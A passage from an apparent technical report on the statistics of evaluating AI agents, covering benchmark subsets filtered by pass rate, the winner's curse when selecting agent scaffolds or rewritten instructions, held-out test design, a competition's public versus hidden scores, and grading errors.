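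The same product, p(1−p), matters in paired comparisons. If a share p of earlier agents passed a task, two of those agents picked at random disagree on it with probability 2p(1−p). That probability is 50% for a task that half of them passed and 18% for one that a tenth passed. Filtering for tasks with middling pass rates therefore keeps many of the tasks on which two agents disagree.

The filter is an approximation because p in the information formula is the new agent's chance of passing, while the filter uses the average pass rate of earlier agents. A task that half of them passed may provide little information about a much stronger agent. A 50% pass rate can also be unrelated to ability. If a faulty grader gives random verdicts, about half the agents pass, but the task's discrimination is zero, so it provides no information.

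Adaptive testing deals with the first problem by choosing each task based on the agent's results so far. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly runs the task with the highest expected information and updates the estimate of the agent's ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) improves the starting estimate by using earlier results for the agent's model and scaffold. But different agents attempt different tasks, which weakens paired comparisons. The raw pass rate also means little, because the procedure steers every agent towards tasks it passes about half the time.

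### The 30–70% filter on eight benchmarks

Ndzomga tested a filter that keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. The test used Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The Terminal-Bench data covered 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, with five runs per task. The other benchmarks had 13 to 38 agents in two scaffolds, mostly with one run per task.

A subset looks better than it is if it is tested on the same agents whose results were used to choose it. Ndzomga avoided this with nested validation, which sets some agents aside, chooses tasks using the other agents' results, and then checks how well those tasks rank or score the agents set aside. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between the subset's ranking of agents and the full benchmark's, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column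 gives the average for 100 random subsets of the same size.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Reduction | Filter | Random subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 56% | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 50% | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 58% | 0.920 | 0.903 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 70% | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 44% | 0.944 | 0.860 |
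| CORE-Bench | 45 | 15 | 67% | 0.901 | 0.780 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | 95 | 68% | 0.921 | 0.808 |

On the eighth benchmark, SciCode, only four of 65 tasks fell within the band, and Ndzomga advises against using the filter there.

The filter clearly beat random subsets on the last three benchmarks in the table. On Terminal-Bench, which has by far the most agents and the least noise from single runs, it made no difference. The filter is also more predictable, because a single random draw can be much worse than the average. On Mini, correlations from single draws ranged from 0.695 to 0.977.

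Across all the tests, the filter averaged 0.910 and greedy selection 0.842, probably because greedy selection fitted quirks of the agents used to choose the tasks. Taking the hardest tasks gave only 0.638, while taking the easiest gave 0.894, nearly as good as the filter, since the easiest tasks on benchmarks with many hard ones mostly lie in the middle band. Most of the filter's benefit seems to come from dropping tasks that almost every agent fails.

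Predicting the actual scores was harder. The next table shows R², the share of the variation in full-benchmark scores that a prediction explains, averaged over the benchmarks using the best selection method for each. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than giving every agent the average score.

| Agents set aside | Spearman | Kendall's tau | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, same scaffold as the rest | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
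| One agent, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent in order of date | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

With a new scaffold, the rank correlation barely fell, but R² dropped from 0.90 to 0.65 and was negative on Online Mind2Web. Rankings hold up better because if a new scaffold makes every predicted score 10 points too high, the agents stay in the same order. Small numbers of agents probably also account for part of the drop in R², since it was lowest for a random fifth of the agents, where most scaffolds were familiar.

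The high rank correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because the full benchmark includes the selected tasks. If all agents were equally good and differed only by luck, their scores on a random 21 of 50 tasks would still have a correlation of about √(21/50), or 0.65, with their full scores, since the same lucky passes count in both. A stricter test would compare subset scores from one run with full scores from another.

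### What a tau of 0.80 leaves out

Kendall's tau is the share of agent pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ordered wrongly is (1 − τ)/2, so the tau of 0.80 for new scaffolds means that the subset orders one pair in ten wrongly. That figure is optimistic because it comes from picking the best method for each benchmark. The average tau over all the methods was 0.73, which means about one pair in seven was ordered wrongly.

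The pairs that a subset orders wrongly are likely to be agents with similar scores. If a subset swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on in a ranking of ten agents, every agent is in the wrong place, but only 5 of the 45 pairs have changed order and tau is still 0.78. A buyer usually wants to choose between the top two or three agents, and a high tau is weak evidence that the subset orders those agents correctly.

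Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used hundreds of language models that answered single questions to measure how often a subset ranks two models in the same order as the full set, depending on the gap between their full-set scores. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions, no method of choosing 10 questions ranked the pair correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, many methods exceeded 90%, including random sampling. Ranking models with similar scores reliably often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the other methods.

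Most agent benchmarks have fewer than 250 tasks, which leaves little room for a subset that reliably ranks agents with similar scores. But the full benchmark often cannot separate such agents either, as with 40.1% of the pairs on Mini. A subset that reverses one of those pairs contradicts an order that had little support.

### Agents stronger than the ones behind the subset

Developers usually test a new agent because they hope it is better than earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined what happens to subset methods in this situation. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks for language and image models, with 50 questions per new model. In one test, the new models were a random quarter of all the models. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half and then had to predict the scores of the top 30%. The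 average errors, in percentage points, included:

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory, combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was much better than the plain average for models similar to those it was fitted to, but three times worse for stronger ones. The earlier models had failed most of the hard questions, so the regression was fitted to few high scores. The plain average avoids this problem because it uses no earlier results.

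AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat the plain average in both tests. It starts from the new model's average on a random sample and corrects for the sample's difficulty. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on every question, then compares the average prediction for the untested questions with that for the tested ones. If the untested questions look harder, it lowers the estimate. A prediction error that is the same on every question cancels out. But doubling the random sample to 100 questions cut the plain average's error for stronger models to 3.1 points, which is lower than AIPW's error with 50 questions.

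A difficulty filter can fail in the same way. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data for Mini, a filter that keeps tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% selects 27 of the 48 tasks, leaving out 20 harder tasks and one easier one. Suppose agent X passes 22 of the selected tasks and one hard task, while agent Y passes 20 of the selected tasks and eight hard ones, and both pass the easy one. X leads by 81% to 74% on the filtered subset, but Y leads by 60% to 50% on all 48 tasks.

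Ndzomga found that task selection got worse over three and a half months of Terminal-Bench submissions, and recommends a new full run after a large jump in capability. Ndzomga also suggests choosing new tasks when the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold seems too low, because it corresponds to roughly one pair in five being ranked in the wrong order, and chance alone would give a correlation of about 0.65 for a subset of this relative size.

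More elaborate selection may not help. *cua-speedrun* reports an experiment in which a coding agent searched for a better way to choose 32 of 107 computer-use tasks and predict the full score from them. The agent had results from six models and tried 34 methods. For each method, it saw the average error from fitting on five models and testing on the sixth. This error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points over the search, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00 points. Each validation was sound on its own, but after many revisions the methods fitted the six models instead of models in general. One unseen model gives only a rough estimate of the true error, but it is enough to show that 0.01 was far too low.

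The same paper cut OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 295 tasks to 50 by matching the pattern of scores in the full set. The average error for agents not used to select the tasks was 2.16 points, about half the 4.02 points for random draws of 50 tasks balanced by difficulty. But the error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51, no better than the random draws of 50, so much of the apparent advantage at 50 is probably luck.

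Complicated methods are hardest to justify when few agents have complete results. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that a method close to random selection had its largest advantage over learned methods there, and stayed competitive even with hundreds of models. According to Ndzomga, the difficulty filter needs at least five to ten agents, and nearer 15 for stable results. If a team had to buy 15 full runs on Mini at $163 each to build the subset, and then saved about $95 per evaluation, it would need 26 later evaluations to recover the cost. Using published results for each task would avoid most of that expense.

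### A subset for one evolving agent

Subsets work best when the same agent needs to be tested repeatedly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers had run a 519-question benchmark 574 times in 52 days, and each run took about three hours. The researchers built their subsets using runs from the first 28 days and tested them on the later runs.

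| Questions run | Random | Stratified by difficulty | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.94 points | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.03 |

These are average errors in the estimated full score. The adaptive method used a version of item response theory that models several kinds of ability. Random sampling would need about 330 questions to match the accuracy this method reached with 200. With 200 or more questions, methods that grouped similar questions, as anchor points do, were less accurate than random sampling.

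The team nevertheless deployed the stratified subset, because a fixed list is simpler to use. The same subset also worked for five other families of agents. However, an error of 1.4 points is still too large for evaluating a change that affects the score by half a point.

### Costs on the tasks left out

A subset that ranks agents well can still give a misleading estimate of what they cost. To estimate the cost of a full run of Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies applied the 30–70% filter and multiplied the average cost per selected task by the full number of tasks. The median estimate was 20.4% below the true cost. The filter excludes tasks with pass rates below 30%, which agents spend longer on. An attempt at one of these cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a task within the filter's range.

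The 27 medium-difficulty tasks are cheaper to run than the average task, making up 56% of the list but only about 44% of the spending. A company that used them to estimate the cost of its own backlog would therefore guess too low, because the backlog also includes hard tasks. A separate random sample of tasks gives a better cost estimate. On Mini, this brought the median estimate to within 1% of the true cost.

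Stopping runs early can also reduce the computation an evaluation needs. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on recorded runs from earlier agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. When either classifier is confident enough, the run stops and the predicted outcome counts as the result. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the agents' steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The method can be combined with a subset, but the average change in score is larger than the typical 0.2-point gap between neighbouring agents at the top of that leaderboard.

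### Spending more on the promising agents

A team that only wants to choose an agent does not need equally good estimates for all the candidates. Successive halving gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the half with the lower pass rates, and gives the survivors more. It repeats this until one is left.

Srinivasan and Menzies replayed successive halving on the leaderboard's recorded results. Running all 34 candidates on the 48 Mini tasks would cost $5,399.89. Successive halving made an acceptable choice 80% of the time after spending $353.62, or 6.55% of the full cost. Reaching the same 80% by running every candidate on the same randomly chosen tasks cost $755.98.

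An acceptable choice here is any agent within the price limit that is statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the full data. On Mini, this can include an agent that trails by 14.6 points. On SciCode, every affordable agent qualifies because no pair can be distinguished. With a quarter of the full budget, the procedure found the highest-scoring affordable agent on Mini only 60.5% of the time, but its choices trailed that agent by 1.4 points on average.

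The exact winner is hard to find because the first rounds can permanently eliminate it after only a few tasks. Spread evenly, $353.62 buys about three tasks per candidate. If two agents with true pass rates of 60% and 40% each attempt three random tasks, the better one scores strictly lower about 18% of the time. Successive halving can find a good agent cheaply, but it cannot rank the rejected ones or determine which of several closely matched top agents is best.

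The replay also assumed that each run's cost was known in advance, which it rarely is. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks.

### When a subset is safe

A subset is enough for a decision if the omitted tasks are unlikely to reverse that decision. If A leads B by L tasks on the subset, B can catch up on the full benchmark only by solving at least L more of the remaining tasks than A. Ndzomga's filter leaves out 29 of Mini's 50 tasks. Suppose that on about 10% of those, only one of the two agents succeeds, and it is equally likely to be either one. A lead of one task then disappears about 38% of the time, a lead of three about 7%, and a lead of five less than 1%. Evaluators can estimate the disagreement rate from earlier results for pairs of similar agents.

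The calculation fails if B is better at the kind of task the subset leaves out, as Y was in the earlier example. A tester can check for this by running both agents on a few randomly chosen tasks from those left out. If either agent passes clearly more of them than earlier agents did, the tester needs to run the full benchmark. The full benchmark is also necessary when the lead is small, or when the decision depends on the score itself and a random sample would be too imprecise.

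A lead that is safe in this sense would hold on the full benchmark, but it is evidence about similar work only if it also passes the paired test. If the subset turns out to be inadequate, little work is wasted, because the tasks already run count towards the full run.

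## Choosing an agent on the tasks that also score it

Developers usually try many versions of an agent, score each one on a set of tasks, and keep the best. If they report that version's score on the same tasks, it will be too high on average, even if nobody cheats and the grader makes no mistakes. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also explains why the automated search for subset methods fit six models but brought no improvement on a seventh.

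### The best of twenty equal candidates

Suppose a developer writes twenty versions of an agent, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and runs each version once on its own random sample of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is 7.1 percentage points. A single version has about a 10% chance of scoring 60% or more, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 88%.

The highest of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average. The highest-scoring version's expected score is therefore about 50 + 1.87 × 7.1, or 63%, which is 13 points above its true success rate. On 50 new tasks it will score 50% on average, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the new tasks are harder.

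Developers normally run all their versions on the same tasks, which makes the excess smaller. As in any paired comparison, shared difficulty cancels out, so the winner benefits only from luck on tasks where the versions' results differ. If two versions typically disagree on a share d of the n tasks, the expected excess of the best of K equally good versions is about

excess = κ_K × √( d / 2n )

where κ_K is the average maximum of K standard normal draws. Two independent samples at a 50% pass rate correspond to d = 50%, which gives 13 points again. If the versions share their tasks and disagree on 20% of them, the excess is 8.4 points.

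| Versions tried | κ_K | 50 separate tasks each | Same 50 tasks, 20% disagreement | Same 500 tasks, 20% disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.0 points | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 13.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 3.5 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from 20 to 100 versions increases it by about a third, while going from 50 to 500 tasks reduces it by about two thirds.

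The formula assumes that all versions are equally good. If some are better than others, the winner is more likely to be one of the better ones, and the excess is smaller. With twenty versions, 50 shared tasks and 20% disagreement, luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the versions' true pass rates also have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the winner scores 11.8 points above the average version, and half of that lead comes from a higher true pass rate.

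A winning agent's score can be inflated by lucky runs and by tasks that happen to suit it. Rerunning the agent on the same tasks corrects only for the lucky runs. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit the scaffold of a travel-planning agent. After each accepted edit, they ran the new scaffold four more times on the 48 development tasks and used the average of those runs as the standard for the next edit. They bound the inflation from run noise by s√(2 ln K), where s is the standard deviation of each measurement and K is the number of candidates. On a 100-point scale, the bound is 5 to 6 points for 10 to 30 candidates with one run per task, and half that with four runs. To check for luck in the choice of tasks, they kept another 72 tasks out of the search.

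### What to hold out for a given claim

A developer can also fit an agent to a benchmark deliberately, by writing what the tasks require into the scaffold. In principle, a table of stored answers could score 100% on many benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that the more general the claim about an agent, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those used in development. They classified 17 agent benchmarks by how general a claim each seemed to support, and checked whether each held out the kind of data that claim requires.

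| What the score is meant to show | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success at one kind of task under fixed conditions | New examples of that task | 1 of 1 |
| Success at one kind of task as conditions change | Examples under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Success at any task in a domain, such as web browsing | New types of task | 1 of 8 |
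| Success in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks in 2024 and found that 12 had no suitable held-out set, even though they accepted a stated plan to create one. Seven of the 12 had neither a held-out set of any kind nor a plan to create one. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess how general a benchmark's designers meant it to be.

"AI Agents That Matter" uses STeP as its main example. STeP then led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, with a score of 35.8%, more than 10 points above the next agent. Its developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for instance, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the site's address. This was reasonable for STeP's purpose, which was to combine fixed procedures for tasks known in advance.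 But the procedure would fail if the site changed its addresses, and it would be useless on a new site. Tasks on unfamiliar websites would have revealed this weakness, but STeP could have passed new Reddit tasks of the same kind using the same procedures.

Studies of automatic scaffold search now hold out data at several of these levels. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searched on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested the resulting scaffold on the other 450. Both groups come from the same twelve projects, so the test supports a claim about new tasks from those projects. *AutoSaddler* (2026) split SWE-bench Pro by repository, training on the browser qutebrowser and testing on three other projects, including Ansible. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) held out tasks from each of its training benchmarks and also tested on five benchmarks that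 the first stage of its search never used.

A held-out set loses its value if developers keep consulting it, because it becomes another development set. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) describes an agent that beat the best existing models in unfamiliar validation environments but did worse than them in unfamiliar test environments. The researchers suspect that their design choices had come to fit the validation environments. They add that such results are rarely published, because researchers who get a poor test score are likely to keep changing the model until it does well.

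### Reported and real gains in self-improvement loops

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the size of the curse in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model saw some of its failures and wrote four new instructions. The loop scored them on a fixed selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured the true effect on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were to sort questions by type (TREC), sort bank customers' queries by topic (Banking77), and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

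In the main experiment, planned in writing beforehand, the final instruction's score on a 16-question selection set was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain from the 16-question loops was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Luck inflated the loops' scores more slowly than twenty independent choices would suggest, because later candidates have to beat the inflated score of a lucky instruction already in place. With 16 questions, when the instruction being replaced had itself won a selection, the measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points expected with fresh questions.

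A larger selection set sometimes also produced a better instruction. On TREC, the smallest model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, the size of the set made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program that rewrites instructions after studying failures and returns the candidate with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, its average gains were:

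| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. However, GEPA's held-out gains were about the same with either set. The small set let it try many more candidates for the same money, which may have made up for the noisier choices. The table therefore shows how misleading a validation score can be, but not that small validation sets always lead to bad choices. GEPA's paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so its published gains don't have this problem.

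None of these experiments involved agents or coding tasks. Agents' results also vary from run to run, and Hu and Tang expect this to make the curse worse.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a change. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule of accepting any improvement with three stricter rules. The first required a significant result on a one-sided McNemar test. The second, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The third combined the measured gain with an estimate of how often rewrites help, based on pilot runs.

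With 16 questions, none of the three methods produced better final instructions overall than the simple rule. Held-out accuracy was 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm and 2.1 points lower with the rule based on pilot runs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The McNemar rule did much worse on TREC, where its gain was 7.4 points lower for the smaller model and 12.3 points lower for the larger one.

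A one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level needs at least five discordant questions, all in favour of the new instruction. On a set of 16, that is a gain of 31 points, so the rule rejects almost every real improvement. The simple rule accepts some harmful changes, but it also accepts the large early gains. In runs where the researchers scored every candidate on held-out questions, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did.

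A strict rule makes the most sense when a wrong change does harm, for example by making an agent slower or harder to maintain. If the aim is only to find a good version, these experiments give no reason to prefer a strict rule. Reporting the gain honestly requires new tasks under any of the rules.

### Evolved scaffolds on unseen tasks

Scaffold search is more prone to overfitting than instruction rewriting, because it can change tools, memory and control code as well as text. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, AHE, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In AHE, a language model used earlier runs to rewrite the scaffold over five rounds. The researchers used 45 tasks for the search and 10 to choose the best scaffold, and held out 34 for the final test.

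On the 34 unseen tasks, the pass rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average change was about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting.

The data support only the weaker conclusion that the search showed no benefit. They don't show whether it overfit or never found much improvement. Each figure is an average of two runs on 34 tasks, so with the run-to-run variation assumed in earlier examples, each change has a standard error of about 6 points. A real gain of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Even when AHE searched and scored on the same 89 tasks with access to the test results, the average pass rate rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. Ten tasks are also too few for choosing a scaffold, since each one accounts for 10 points of the score.

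Its comparison with plain retries is more convincing. The search attempts each task five times and reached a pass@5 of 79.0%, while five attempts with the original scaffold reached 82.0%. Anyone who compared AHE's 79.0% with the original scaffold's 67.6% would credit the new scaffold with a gain that came from repeated attempts.

Wang and colleagues found large gains when the agent could adapt its scaffold to one game at a time. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules players have to discover. Under the same limit on actions, it scored 77.5 with an evolving scaffold and 43.3 when it could only build on its earlier attempts. The claim here is about learning a particular game, so scoring the agent on that game is appropriate.

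Gains have also held up on sealed tasks. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for agents that operate a desktop computer. It randomly divided the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified into 80 for the search, 80 for validation and 201 for a final test. The search ran each of its tasks three times and had access to the details of those runs, but it received only average scores from the validation tasks. It adopted an edit only if neither the search average nor the validation average fell, at least one of them rose, and the agent's behaviour changed in the way the search had predicted.

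| Model | Gain on search tasks | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on sealed test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.4 points | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.2 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 6.3 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 6.3 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

All six models gained on the sealed tasks, by 5.4 points on average. This is a little over half of the 9.9-point gain on the search tasks, and selection would produce such a drop. Each sealed gain probably has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two OpenCUA gains could be due to chance, but the other four are too large for that. The headline gain of 12.3 points for Qwen3-VL-32B covers all 361 tasks, including the 160 that guided the search, so the sealed gain of 10.2 points is the better estimate.

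A random split shows that the gains extend to similar tasks. Yang and colleagues also moved two of the finished scaffolds to WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark on a different operating system, changing only the code that connects the agent to the platform. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 6.5 points there and GPT-5 gained 13.9.

The travel-planning scaffolds of Tian and colleagues also raised scores on the 72 held-out tasks, by 13.3 points on a 100-point scale for a small model and 11.9 for a larger one. The larger model had gained only 5.6 points on the development tasks, so a difference between development and held-out gains is not always a sign of overfitting. In this study, the score of an unchanged setup could drift by up to 5 points from one night to the next.

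Evidence on moving to new types of task is less encouraging. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) optimized one scaffold for three text-classification datasets and then tested it on three others in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. The single-attempt pass rate rose slightly on two of them. On all three, however, the optimized scaffold solved fewer questions than the original when each had 64 attempts per question and needed only one success.

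These studies differ in too many ways to show what makes a gain last. The successful ones measured each candidate several times, and most of their agents started from low scores, with many failures that a better scaffold could fix. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves less room for a better scaffold to help, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

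### Correcting the score after selection

The simplest correction is to choose the agent on one set of tasks and score it on another. With 100 tasks, a developer might compare all twenty versions on 50 and run only the winner on the other 50. The second score is not inflated, because luck on the first 50 tasks doesn't carry over. It is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for an agent that passes half the tasks. The developer is also a little more likely to miss the best version, because the comparison uses 50 tasks instead of 100.

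To report an improvement, the developer also has to run the starting version on the second set. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 questions that their loops had never used for selection. Scoring the first and current instructions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, and the average bias disappeared. The remaining error is close to what the paired formula gives for 64 tasks when two versions disagree on a fifth of them. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

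Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate correction called SIREN. It starts when the search is over and needs a pool of tasks that the search did not use:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the best candidates and run all of them on the pool.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Give each candidate a weight based on its result on the scoring part, with more weight for higher scores.
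4. Average the candidates' held-out results using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits and average the estimates.

A bootstrap that randomly reweights the tasks then gives a confidence interval, accounting for each task's effect on both the choice and the score. Every task can therefore be used for both, and the result doesn't depend on the luck of a single split. The method can also compare several search procedures or search budgets, with intervals adjusted for the number of comparisons. In tests on exam questions with eleven language models, the correction could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

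But SIREN estimates something different from the score of the chosen agent. Its weights follow the softmax formula

weight of candidate k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)

where s_k is the candidate's score between 0 and 1, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The main experiments use τ = 1. With two candidates that score 40% and 60%, the weights are then 45% and 55%, and the estimate is 51%. A developer who deploys the second candidate wants to know about the 60%. A smaller τ would bring the estimate closer to the winner's score, but the mathematical guarantees require the weights to change smoothly with the scores, and they don't cover simply picking the winner. They also treat the shortlist as fixed, so the interval leaves out how much the result would vary if the search ran again.

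For a team that wants to know how good its chosen agent is, the simple method of running the search's winner on all the unused tasks is better than SIREN. It gives an unbiased score, and SIREN requires a pool of unused tasks anyway. It is also much cheaper for agents. At $2 per run, scoring one agent on 200 tasks costs $400, while scoring a shortlist of ten costs $4,000. SIREN is more useful to researchers who study tuning procedures and can afford to run every candidate.

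### Public and hidden scores in the AssetOpsBench competition

Competitions often deal with selection by showing teams a public score during development and then scoring their agents on a hidden test at the end. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, examined how well the public and hidden scores agreed in a contest on industrial maintenance. The agents answered requests about equipment such as chillers, for example to list the faults a given sensor can detect. In the planning track, teams improved the agent's plans while the organizers kept the execution code fixed. In the execution track, it was the other way round.

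Of 149 registered teams, 11 received a final ranking. Public and hidden scores came from separate sets of 11 scenarios, so each scenario was worth 9.1 points. The organizers ran each team's best public entry in each track on the hidden scenarios, which gave 20 planning entries and 13 execution entries.

The paper gives two rank correlations for planning. One is 0.69 for 20 entries. The other is 0.62 with p = 0.04, a p-value that fits 11 entries and not 20, so it probably refers to the 11 ranked teams. For execution, the correlation is −0.13 with p = 0.71. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting the correlation r to

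z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of entries, and converting back.

| Track | Entries | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
| Planning | probably 11 | 0.62 | 0.03 to 0.89 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

The correlation's interval is too wide to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. The data are compatible with a moderate positive relationship and with a strong negative one. The contrast between the tracks is also uncertain. If the planning correlation is 0.62 with 11 entries, the two correlations differ by only about 1.8 standard errors.

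With only 11 scenarios, the correlation would be weak even if the public and hidden tests measured exactly the same ability. The expected correlation is V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the teams' true ability and N is the variance due to luck. If two agents disagree on 30% of scenarios, the standard deviation due to luck is about 12 points for each score. If the teams' true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points, the expected correlation is only 0.3, which is well inside the interval for execution. It is safer to conclude that 11 scenarios and 13 entries are too few to show whether public execution scores are informative, so a buyer still has no good reason to rely on them.

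The average planning score fell from 54.0 on the public scenarios to 42.7 on the hidden ones, while the average execution score fell by only 1.4 points. The winner's curse could produce a planning drop of about this size, because the organizers used each team's best public entry. But the hidden planning scenarios may also have been harder, since an entry equivalent to the unmodified starter code fell from 72.7 to 54.5.

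The hidden test was also less demanding than the paper suggests. The paper says the hidden scenarios come from unseen types of equipment, but the published lists show close variants of the public ones. One public request is for all events of a certain machine in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart is for those from the first week of June. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, the hidden test holds out new examples of the same tasks, so even a strong correlation would have been little evidence about other equipment.

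The final ranking gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one. The winning team scored 45.5 on the hidden scenarios in both tracks, while the team in fourth place scored 54.5 in planning and 63.6 in execution. Those gaps amount to one and two scenarios, too small to show that the fourth team's agents were better. With 100 scenarios in each set, the expected correlation between public and hidden scores would be about 0.8 under the same assumptions about luck and ability, and a correlation near zero would be good evidence that the public score was misleading.

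## Broken tasks and grading errors

Scoring an agent on tasks that nobody used to develop it avoids the winner's curse, but the score is still wrong if some tasks are impossible or the grader makes mistakes. The grader can accept a faulty solution (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail). These errors can reverse a ranking only if they affect some agents more than others.

### Equal and unequal errors

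Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 50. If the grader rejects a fifth of each agent's correct solutions, A scores 48 and B scores 40. A still leads, but by 8 points instead of 10. Now suppose the grader accepts every correct solution, but also accepts 10% of A's 40 wrong solutions and 30% of B's 50. A scores 64 and B scores 65, so the weaker agent ranks higher.

In general, if the grader fails a share f of correct solutions and passes a share g of wrong ones,

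observed score = g + (1 − f − g) × true score

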